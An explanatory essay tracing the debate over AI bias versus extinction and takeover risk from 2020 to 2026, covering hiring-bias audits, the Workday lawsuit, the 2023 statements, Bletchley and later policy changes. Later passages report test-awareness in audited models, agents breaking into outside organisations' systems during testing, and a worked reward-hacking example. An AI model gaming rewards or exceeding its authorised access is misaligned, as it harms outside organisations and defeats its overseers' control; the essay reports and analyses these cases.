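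The title refers to their view that a language model joins words according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, as ELIZA's users did, and so may trust fluent text that is false or bigoted. People disagree about whether this description fits later models, which can solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. The argument about data does not depend on the answer, because even a model that understood everything it read would have learned from a collection in which some people had written far more than others.

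In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the team had not allowed the usual two weeks for internal review and the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru asked who had made the criticisms, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. On 2 December the company told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She said it had fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 the company dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of its systems.

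Dean's criticisms may have been fair, but academic papers often omit relevant work, and reviewers usually respond by asking for changes. Google also had a commercial interest in language models, which it was already using in its search engine. The case showed that a company could pay for research on present-day harms and still stop its staff from publishing it. The dispute had no connection with fear of takeover, although Gebru later became one of the best-known critics of that fear. Google failed to stop the paper, which appeared in March 2021 and probably had far more readers than it would have had without the quarrel.

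### Language models as recruiters

Employers soon began to use language models to screen job applicants, which directly tested the warnings about biased text. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) summarises two audits of earlier models. A 2024 audit found that systems that search through résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of comparisons. A 2025 audit using more than 360,000 résumés found that leading models gave lower scores to Black men but higher scores to Black women.

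In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) measured how racial bias in language models' hiring decisions changed over time. They took about 6,000 real American job advertisements, created pairs of applicants who were identical except for a name that sounded Black or white, and asked 14 models whether each applicant should get a telephone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose only the white applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap that researchers had found when they sent similar applications to large American employers.

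None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by as much as three percentage points, and most also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct the models after their initial training first overshot and then came closer to neutral. That would fit the results for OpenAI's models, where the gap went from 2.1 points in favour of white names in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black names in 2024 and almost nothing in 2026. But one model is weak evidence about a whole generation, and Gao and colleagues did not test the training itself. An overall figure for race can also hide opposite effects on men and women, like those in the 2025 audit. Reversing the bias also does not fix the problem, because a preference for Black applicants or for women is still discrimination.

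Newer models did better still in a test of hiring, lending and emergency medicine. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models and made 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups. None showed a reliable difference after they allowed for the number of comparisons. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in earlier work, but they could not do so for lending or emergency medicine. Their conclusions rest on names attached to 12 invented profiles in each field.

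Vohra and Ravikiran also ran into a problem that Bostrom had predicted for much more powerful machines: a system may behave differently if it recognises a test. When they showed a model the same application under four names, it nearly always identified the exercise as a test of fairness, and it always ranked the four equally. It did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby, so there is no sign that it was concealing a racial preference. Because an auditor learns nothing from such ties, they hid the comparison among applicants of varying quality. The models then mentioned fairness only 2 per cent of the time when asked openly what the requests were for, and the results still showed no reliable racial difference.

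The order of the list did affect the rankings. Applicants listed first gained about a tenth of a position, at least as much as any group gained or lost because of its names. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found something similar in *Can AI Judge You?*, which tested four models on 210 résumés. They detected little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian surnames associated with protected castes, but when a model had to choose between two applicants, changing their order often changed its choice. Such an effect is unfair to individuals even if it is random. It becomes bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense if an employer always lists applicants alphabetically and some groups have names late in the alphabet.

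The favourable results do not extend to every model. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested six small models that anyone can run on an ordinary computer. Women got lower recommendations for jobs advertised with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and applicants who were not white got much lower ones when the advertisement asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit". Most of the effect came from profiles stating each person's sex or race outright, which real résumés seldom do. In the test of sex, the job titles changed along with the wording, so part of that difference may come from the kind of job. Even so, an employer who picks a small, free model cannot rely on an audit of a large commercial one.

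### The case against Workday

The best-known court case is against Workday, a company whose software helps employers sort job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023 after employers using the software had rejected him for about a hundred jobs. He argued that the software had a *disparate impact*, meaning that it put some groups at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it to.

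Workday replied that its customers made the decisions. Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's claim that the company was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to it, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, a step for which Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday has also argued that federal law gives job applicants no right to bring an age claim based on disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two appeals courts elsewhere agreed, though the California court had decided the opposite in 2017.

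On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of an expanded complaint. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) describes one surviving argument, that the software uses gaps in employment as a *proxy*, or stand-in, for something else. People who have been seriously ill are more likely to have such gaps, even though a gap may look relevant to a job. The complaint also raises a question of data quality. Jill Hughes, one of the new plaintiffs, says that some rejections wrongly stated that she lacked a minimum requirement, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

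Workday denies all of this, saying that its technology considers only job qualifications, that it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and that customers keep full control of hiring. Human control may be a weaker safeguard than this suggests. In an experiment with 528 people that Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite, participants who screened résumés with a moderately biased AI followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

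The June ruling was mostly about procedure and was not a finding that the software discriminates, as lawyers point out in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Public audits of language models cannot settle whether it does, because they test different software on invented applicants. That would require Workday's records of how it scored real people, along with enough information about their qualifications to compare similarly qualified applicants. ProPublica could make this kind of comparison for COMPAS because it obtained the scores under Florida's open-records law, but no such law lets a reporter obtain a private company's rankings of job applicants.

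## The extinction statements of 2023 and the distraction argument

In March 2023, a month after Derek Mobley sued Workday over its hiring software, the Future of Life Institute called on every AI laboratory to pause training its most powerful systems for at least six months. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and released a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By November 2023, governments were discussing loss of control over AI at an international summit, and the dispute of 2016 had drawn in trade unions, human rights groups and an American vice president.

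### The pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose one if companies refused. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to agree on safety rules. Because a system's power is hard to predict before training, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested limiting the computation used in training instead.

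More than 27,000 people had signed by early May. They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, as well as Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09, and Benjamin Kuipers, who had found merit in Weizenbaum's book in 1976.

The letter never uses the word "extinction" and is less about it than its reputation suggests. The institute first asked whether people should let machines spread "propaganda and untruth", then asked about automating all jobs, developing nonhuman minds that might replace people, and risking the loss of control of civilisation. The letter covers misinformation, but its main text never mentions discrimination or biased decisions. Some of its proposals would still help with both. Independent audits and legal liability for harm could protect job applicants from unfair rejection as well as reduce the risks of superintelligence.

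The first work the institute cited in support was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation and replied on 31 March in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They agreed that companies should watermark synthetic images and text, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed such proposals. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

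"None" was an exaggeration, since the letter's call for watermarks addressed synthetic media and the institute had objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But the letter did ignore the workers who label data and the artists whose work companies had taken. The four researchers also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds". They thought it encouraged people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it. They wanted laws requiring companies to document and disclose their training data.

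The same day, the Future of Life Institute replied that discrimination and bias were "deeply concerning" and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges", and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. Mitchell was unconvinced by the letter's priorities, saying in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." None of the leading laboratories paused as the letter had asked.

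### One sentence on extinction and an editorial against it

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

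The sentence leaves out how extinction would happen, so a signatory may not have been thinking of a takeover. The list of signatories is therefore good evidence that prominent people thought extinction deserved attention, but weaker evidence that they expected machines to seize power.

The organisers openly wanted more attention for extreme risks. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that such concerns could be difficult to voice. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming extreme. But the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also spoke of dealing with misinformation and malicious use, and the press release called it crucial to address harms people were already suffering.

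In late June *Nature*'s editors published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and wanted serious discussion of actual risks instead. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that this was irresponsible. Neither was a neutral observer, since Huw Price, a philosopher, had signed the pause letter and Matthew Connelly, a historian, directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

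Price and Connelly argued that the evidence people need before dismissing a danger depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Emergency doctors test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home someone with a serious heart problem would be much worse than running an unnecessary test. Price and Connelly also recalled the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Price and Connelly wanted a much stricter standard than the shuttle's for a danger to eight billion people. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, they suggested commercial aviation's accident rate, which they estimated at one serious accident in 10 million flights. They did not believe that *Nature*'s editors could know the risk from AI was that low.

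This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the risk outright. But it doesn't help a newspaper decide how much space to give the risk, or a government how much money to spend on it. Airline risk can be estimated from past accidents, but human extinction has no such record, and few imaginable disasters can be shown to have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. Price and Connelly set AI apart from other imaginable disasters by pointing to the leading scientists who were worried about it, though other leading scientists were not.

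### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the war. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, says the summit would focus on two dangers from the most capable systems, misuse and loss of control. The government said it was not minimising misinformation, bias or automation, but thought existing international bodies and national governments could deal with them better.

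More than 100 organisations, including Amnesty International and the main British and American union federations, protested in a letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their complaint that the summit was a "closed door event" about remote risks. People were already losing their jobs "by algorithm", they wrote, and lenders were profiling borrowers by postcode, much as American lenders could in the 1970s. Damini Satija pointed out in Amnesty International UK's *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of technology* that Sunak had just promoted AI for catching benefit fraud without mentioning research on discrimination by such systems.

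Twenty-eight countries and the European Union then agreed to the text published by the UK Government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Declaration mentions present-day harms, listing fairness, privacy and "bias mitigation" among the issues to address. It adds the danger of deceptive content and calls all of these "critically important". It mentions disinformation again as something that more capable systems might make worse. The Declaration contains neither "extinction" nor "existential", and its strongest warning is of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But its agenda for joint work covers only risks from the most capable systems. The protesters would have been right to say that the governments had planned little joint work on bias, even though the Declaration mentions it.

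The discussions had a similar balance. Of the four roundtables on types of risk, three dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one with effects on society. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models did not pose an existential risk. They needed people to prompt them and generally failed at long plans. Future models might do better, and participants thought there was too little evidence to rule out a threat from them. The roundtable on society used "existential" to refer to the survival of certain institutions and rights rather than of humanity, calling the risks from known systems "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

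The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records disagreement about which risks should take priority. Participants also discussed biased training data and wanted current harms tackled with the same energy as future ones.

US vice president Kamala Harris took up the disagreement over the word "existential" in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, said people often used the word for AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. She did not mention machines escaping control. She then asked whether it was not also existential for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a family to have a young father imprisoned because of biased face recognition. She wanted AI safety to cover the "full spectrum"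 of risks.

Harris's wider use of "existential" makes it harder to distinguish one man's ruin from the end of humanity, though the two differ in scale and need different precautions. But she was making the political point that people already suffering serious harm should not have to wait. She also announced that ten foundations had committed $200 million to aims such as protecting workers and preventing discrimination.

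### The premises of the distraction argument

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) put the critics' worry in one question: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Most critics made the case in short articles and interviews and left some of the steps out. Swoboda and colleagues therefore reconstructed the argument from such sources, without claiming that any one critic accepted all of it. A full version needs at least these premises:

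1. The attention, money and lawmaking time available for the dangers of AI are limited.
2. Talk of takeover or extinction takes a large share of them.
3. Without that talk, much of this share would go to present-day harms.
4. AI companies gain from the shift.

Critics conclude that people should talk less about takeover and more about present-day harms.

The first premise holds only if total attention to AI grows too little to make room for the new concern. One could test this by comparing the total number of articles, grants or hearings about AI before and after the statements of 2023. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* makes a milder argument from limited resources, recommending that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks while still taking the existential threat seriously. This judgement about priorities does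 not depend on showing that earlier warnings did any damage.

Testing the second premise calls for a count, and the result could depend on who does the counting. An opinion article from TRT World described the pause letter as raising the prospect of human extinction. A researcher who accepted that description would count the letter as extinction talk, while one who went by the letter's wording might divide it between misinformation, jobs and loss of control. Relying on a single event can also mislead. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* judged that the Bletchley summit had brought long-term risks to the forefront, but in the same week President Biden issued an order on AI that also dealt with privacy and discrimination.

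The third premise is the hardest to test because it is about what would have happened otherwise. Researchers could run an experiment in which some people read about extinction, others read something else, and both groups then say how much they worry about biased decisions. This would test the BMJ's suggestion that bias seems trivial compared with extinction, but it would not show how ministers choose priorities when time is short. Researchers would have to compare laws and budgets to find that out.

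Erich Grunewald complained in a December 2023 essay that people on both sides of the distraction argument had confidently asserted their views without looking for evidence. He looked at new policies, web searches, the social media followings of AI ethics researchers, and the funding of groups that worked on current harms. He also considered whether one environmental cause had taken attention from another. None of this was conclusive, but he thought it gave some reason to doubt that concern about existential risk had so far reduced attention to current harms.

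The fourth premise requires evidence of what companies asked for and what they received. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* notes that competitors could copy ChatGPT, so established companies might use fear to obtain rules that protect them from competitors. If, for example, every developer of a powerful model needed a licence that cost $20 million a year, OpenAI could easily pay, but a small competitor might have to close. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to a Senate committee. A month later *Time* reported that his company had lobbied European officials not to classify general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk under the AI Act, which would have made them subject to strict rules on data quality.

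That looks bad for OpenAI, which wanted rules for future systems and fewer rules for the system it was selling. But it had sent its arguments to the EU in 2022, before the extinction statement, so it didn't need the statement to lobby against those rules. The distraction argument also doesn't depend on the fourth premise. If takeover talk left biased systems unregulated, those systems would harm people just as much whether or not any company profited.

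Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a fifth, that present-day harms deserve the attention more. A fire alarm interrupts a meeting, but it isn't a distraction if the building is on fire. Critics therefore have to argue that takeover is very unlikely, or that working on it now achieves little. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues the second, on the grounds that uncertainty grows so fast as we look further ahead that planning for far-off developments becomes impractical. If so, that is a good reason to spend less on the problem, whether or not the money would go to anything else.

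In "Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks" (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher drew a related distinction between evaluating particular risks and examining the politics of risk, which includes who benefits when a risk becomes prominent. *Nature*'s editors mixed the two when they called warnings "fearmongering", because a warning can serve someone's interests and still be accurate. Sætra and Danaher feared that if the two sides could not discuss risks properly, society might manage neither short-term nor long-term risks.

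### Replies and the reverse charge

One reply is that the two concerns may help each other. Price and Connelly suggested that if addictive software damages people's mental health, society will be less able to deal with every other threat. The warnings of 2023 also gave critics an audience. Reuters reported Mitchell's views because of the pause letter, and more than 100 organisations used the Bletchley summit to publicise unfair dismissals and loan decisions. But the critics had to use some of that publicity to argue about the letter and the summit, and they might have preferred an occasion of their own.

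Another reply is that the same measures may address both problems. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. The measures proposed in 2023 overlapped only partly. The Future of Life Institute and the DAIR group both wanted watermarks and wanted companies to be held responsible for the harm their systems caused. But a rule that applies only above a certain amount of computation would not cover COMPAS, which needs hardly any. And a datasheet describing a model's training data might show whose writing was missing, but not whether the model would resist being switched off.

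A company's motives are a reason to discount its own claims and look for evidence from others, but not to reject the warnings themselves. Some of the most prominent warnings came from people with less to gain. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had left Google that May to speak freely about the risks.

People worried about takeover also made the opposite accusation, that dismissing future risks was itself a distraction. If learning to control advanced AI takes decades, editorials telling scientists to stop talking about it could waste some of that time. Bristow and colleagues also record their complaint that critics often answered them with labels such as "fetish" or "pseudo-religious" instead of arguments. Companies could also gain from dismissing future risks. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said around the time of the summit that speculative predictions should not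 crowd out nearer challenges. Meta was giving away its models for anyone to use, so strict controls on powerful models could have hurt its plans.

Supporters of the reverse charge would have to show that talk about bias took attention that would otherwise have gone to the control of advanced AI. The original charge needs the same kind of evidence, because an editor who dropped a story about extinction might have replaced it with one about the price of AI shares rather than one about present-day harms.

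### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind the warnings

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went beyond the distraction argument and attacked the ideas that had led many people to worry about takeover. They named these ideas *TESCREAL*, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

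In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), Gebru and Torres traced these movements to *eugenics*, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argued that the same ideas had inspired the race to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. In their view, people who promise utopia from AGI and people who fear extinction from it belong to the same tradition, and both make the race seem more important than the workers and communities it harms.

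Some of the history supports them. Yudkowsky began by trying to bring about superintelligence, and Bostrom was a leading transhumanist. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that humanity would become less intelligent because less intelligent people had more children, although he expected other developments to make this irrelevant first.

The criticism of longtermism is also about values and doesn't depend on this ancestry. TRT World quotes Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" would be worth at least 10 billion lives. That reduction is one part in 100 million, so the claim assumes that the future could contain at least a billion billion lives. Anyone who reasons this way can justify neglecting almost any harm to people alive today.

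Bristow and colleagues record two answers to Gebru and Torres, that they combine distinct ideas and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who warn of it believe. The earlier history of the warnings supports both answers. Wiener explained in 1960 how people could lose control of a machine that carried out a badly chosen purpose, and his argument does not involve an improved human species or trillions of future people. Concern about extinction does not require longtermism either. A 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people now alive is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths. People disagree about whether the chance is anywhere near 1 per cent, but the history of transhumanism cannot settle that.

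Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument that doesn't depend on where the ideas came from. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it must carry. Nobody can list every use of a system meant to do almost anything, so nobody can check that it is safe for all of them. Gebru and Torres recommended building systems with narrow, well-defined purposes. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had raised a similar objection to military AI in the 1980s, and many people who fear takeover would accept the argument. The Future of Life Institute had asked laboratories to pause work on powerful general systems for six months, but Gebru and Torres opposed building AGI at all.

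## Shifts in government policy and the renewed dispute, 2024–2026

When Rishi Sunak founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The Independent reported his statement again when his successors narrowed the institute's remit. The United States set up an institute of the same name. By the middle of 2025, both governments had removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and the British government had also dropped bias from its institute's work.

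### Britain takes bias out of the remit

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

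Ten days later, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name better reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". His claim is hard to reconcile with Sunak's remit, but it may accurately describe what the staff did. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, also said it had concentrated on security from the start. If so, people concerned about bias lost a promise, but no active research programme ended.

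Some work on bias continued elsewhere in government. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and to his department's work on assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He also wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but cited no survey.

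Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. UKTN (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing". One practical reason to worry was that the AI Security Institute tests new models in cooperation with the companies that make them, and Kyle did not say that anybody else would test the same models for discrimination.

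This decision fits the distraction argument better than any other policy change of these years, because an institute founded largely out of concern about extreme risks kept its focus on them and dropped bias. But Kyle focused mostly on weapons, hacking and crime, which all involve people misusing AI, rather than on takeover. He mentioned loss of control near the end, citing a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, that risks might also come "from the models themselves". He justified the overall change on grounds of national security and economic growth.

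### Washington drops "safety" and "fairness" together

Three days before Kyle's announcement, US Vice President JD Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025) reported that Vance said he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity". He added that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" and referred derisively to Kamala Harris's 2023 speech, according to The Journal.

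Harris had wanted AI safety to cover present-day harms too. Vance dismissed both safety and her speech, and so rejected her wide definition as well as the narrow one. Sixty countries signed a declaration in Paris in favour of AI that is, among other things, "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States and Britain did not sign, and Fox News reported that neither had made its reasons clear.

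In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove all references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems.

President Trump also signed an order that month barring federal agencies from buying chatbots with a partisan bias. The order counts diversity programmes and critical race theory as such bias and calls them "an existential threat to reliable AI" (Michigan Public, 2025). This gave another meaning to "existential", a word people had been arguing over two years earlier.

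Researchers who measure bias test whether a system treats some groups worse than others, but in the order, bias means that a chatbot's answers favour a political view. The two standards can conflict. If a company found that its language model marked down Black applicants and retrained it to remove the difference, one official might call this correcting an error and another might call it promoting diversity. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the administration was attacking measures meant to reduce racial and gender bias. The order applies only to federal purchases, but a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to be careful about such retraining in all its products.

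NIST changed its vocabulary in two steps. In its 2023 notice *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, it invited organisations to join a research consortium and asked for expertise in subjects that included AI safety, responsible AI, AI fairness and the documentation of data. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had dropped the first three subjects from a new agreement for members and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". In May 2026 NIST removed the word "Safety" from the consortium's name. The US AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about a year earlier, according to MeriTalk.

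The NIST (2026) notice cites the Action Plan as one reason for the new direction. NIST lists six task groups for the renamed consortium, and none covers discrimination. One group has "Bias Effects" in its title, but it works with an intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Another group is writing standard templates for documenting data sets and models, much as Gebru and her colleagues proposed in 2018. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

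Concern about takeover and concern about fairness both lost ground in federal policy in the same round of changes. The government renamed the institute associated with the first and dropped the word "safety". This is evidence against the idea that concern about takeover pushed fairness out, since it should then have gained ground. The renamed center still evaluates the most capable models, so federal work on dangerous capabilities continued, while the lists don't show the same for work on discrimination. But the simplest explanation for both losses is that the government wanted fewer restraints on AI companies and regarded both concerns as obstacles.

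### Delay in Europe and new laws in American states

The European Union postponed part of its AI Act in 2026. Duties for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The postponed duties include the data quality requirements in Article 10. Until they apply, people in Europe who are rejected by a hiring program because its data was unrepresentative must rely on older laws against discrimination. The European Commission had argued for the delay partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

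The same amendments banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Legislators therefore delayed action on one present-day harm while acting quickly on another, probably in part because the ban is easier to write. Hardly anyone defends such images, and an inspector can recognise one. Enforcing Article 10, by contrast, requires someone to decide which groups a data set should represent and how many errors are too many. Fear of takeover explains neither decision, and the Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models had already begun to apply in 2025.

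American states passed laws on both concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. Legislators could support both laws because New York's is aimed at a few very large companies and Illinois's at almost every employer.

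### Loss of control with present-day victims

In July 2026, AI *agents*, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' computer security skills and had meant to confine them. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations without authorisation during tests.

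People who warn of takeover had long predicted that machines would ignore the limits their makers set, and now machines had done so, affecting real organisations. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who describe themselves as sceptical of talk about extinction, saw little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition. They blamed training that had rewarded undetected cheating, a test that contained impossible tasks, and a poorly secured enclosure. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products.

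Suppose a program in training earns one point for each task it appears to complete. Out of 100 tasks, honest attempts succeed on 20. Cheating appears to succeed on 60, but the checkers catch 10 of those. The program earns 50 points by cheating and 20 by honest work, so training strengthens cheating even though everyone involved wanted honest work. This is the reward hacking that Amodei and Olah's team had described in 2016, and it resembles Wiener's war game.

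The explanation makes the incident less mysterious but not harmless. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, argued that a mediocre AI system can be dangerous if it is unreliable and has enough access to the world. On this view, it matters little whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face had any wishes of their own.

The Breakthrough Journal writers also objected that every well-known incident had involved models in tests meant to push them to their limits. They found no clear evidence of dangerous behaviour by commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and they compared the tests to flights that deliberately strain a prototype aircraft. The comparison works well for tests that stay inside the laboratory, but if a test harms people outside it, the fact that it was a test is little comfort to them.

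These cases are hard to place on either side of the old division. On the scales that Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed, they have the marks of a "near-term" problem, because the technology already exists, the effects were immediate and the harm is well established. But a system acting outside its makers' control is the failure that people had labelled "long-term". The cases were also far from a takeover, since the agents gained no lasting power over anybody. According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, published before the summer's incidents, had concluded that current systems could not yet evade monitoring, follow long-term plans and resist shutdown well enough to cause a general loss of control. A break-in at one company is evidence that a smaller failure of the same kind can already happen, though it does not refute that conclusion.

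### The warnings of September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Prospect reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

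Ten per cent is a million times the crude upper limit on acceptable risk that Price and Connelly had suggested in 2023. Such a number is hard to interpret. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp distinguish two kinds of probability. Anyone can check the chance that a coin lands heads by tossing it many times, but a researcher who gives the chance of human extinction is reporting a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Stating that judgement as a percentage can make it look more exact than it is.

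Their objection is sound, but the risk would matter even if Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction still means an expected loss of 800,000 lives. A critic would have to argue that the chance is far smaller still, or that nobody can usefully reduce it.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate how fast they develop AI, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

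Some in Congress wanted much more, and that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit the development of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until the government had written safety rules, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

### Gebru on marketing and liability

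Timnit Gebru argued that AI companies were using fear of superintelligence to avoid responsibility for products that do not work properly. In September, according to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she said OpenAI used advances in difficult mathematics to persuade ordinary people that superintelligence was near. She said politicians then relied on press releases instead of asking mathematicians, and produced badly written bills more and more often. She named bias and misinformation as harms people were already suffering.

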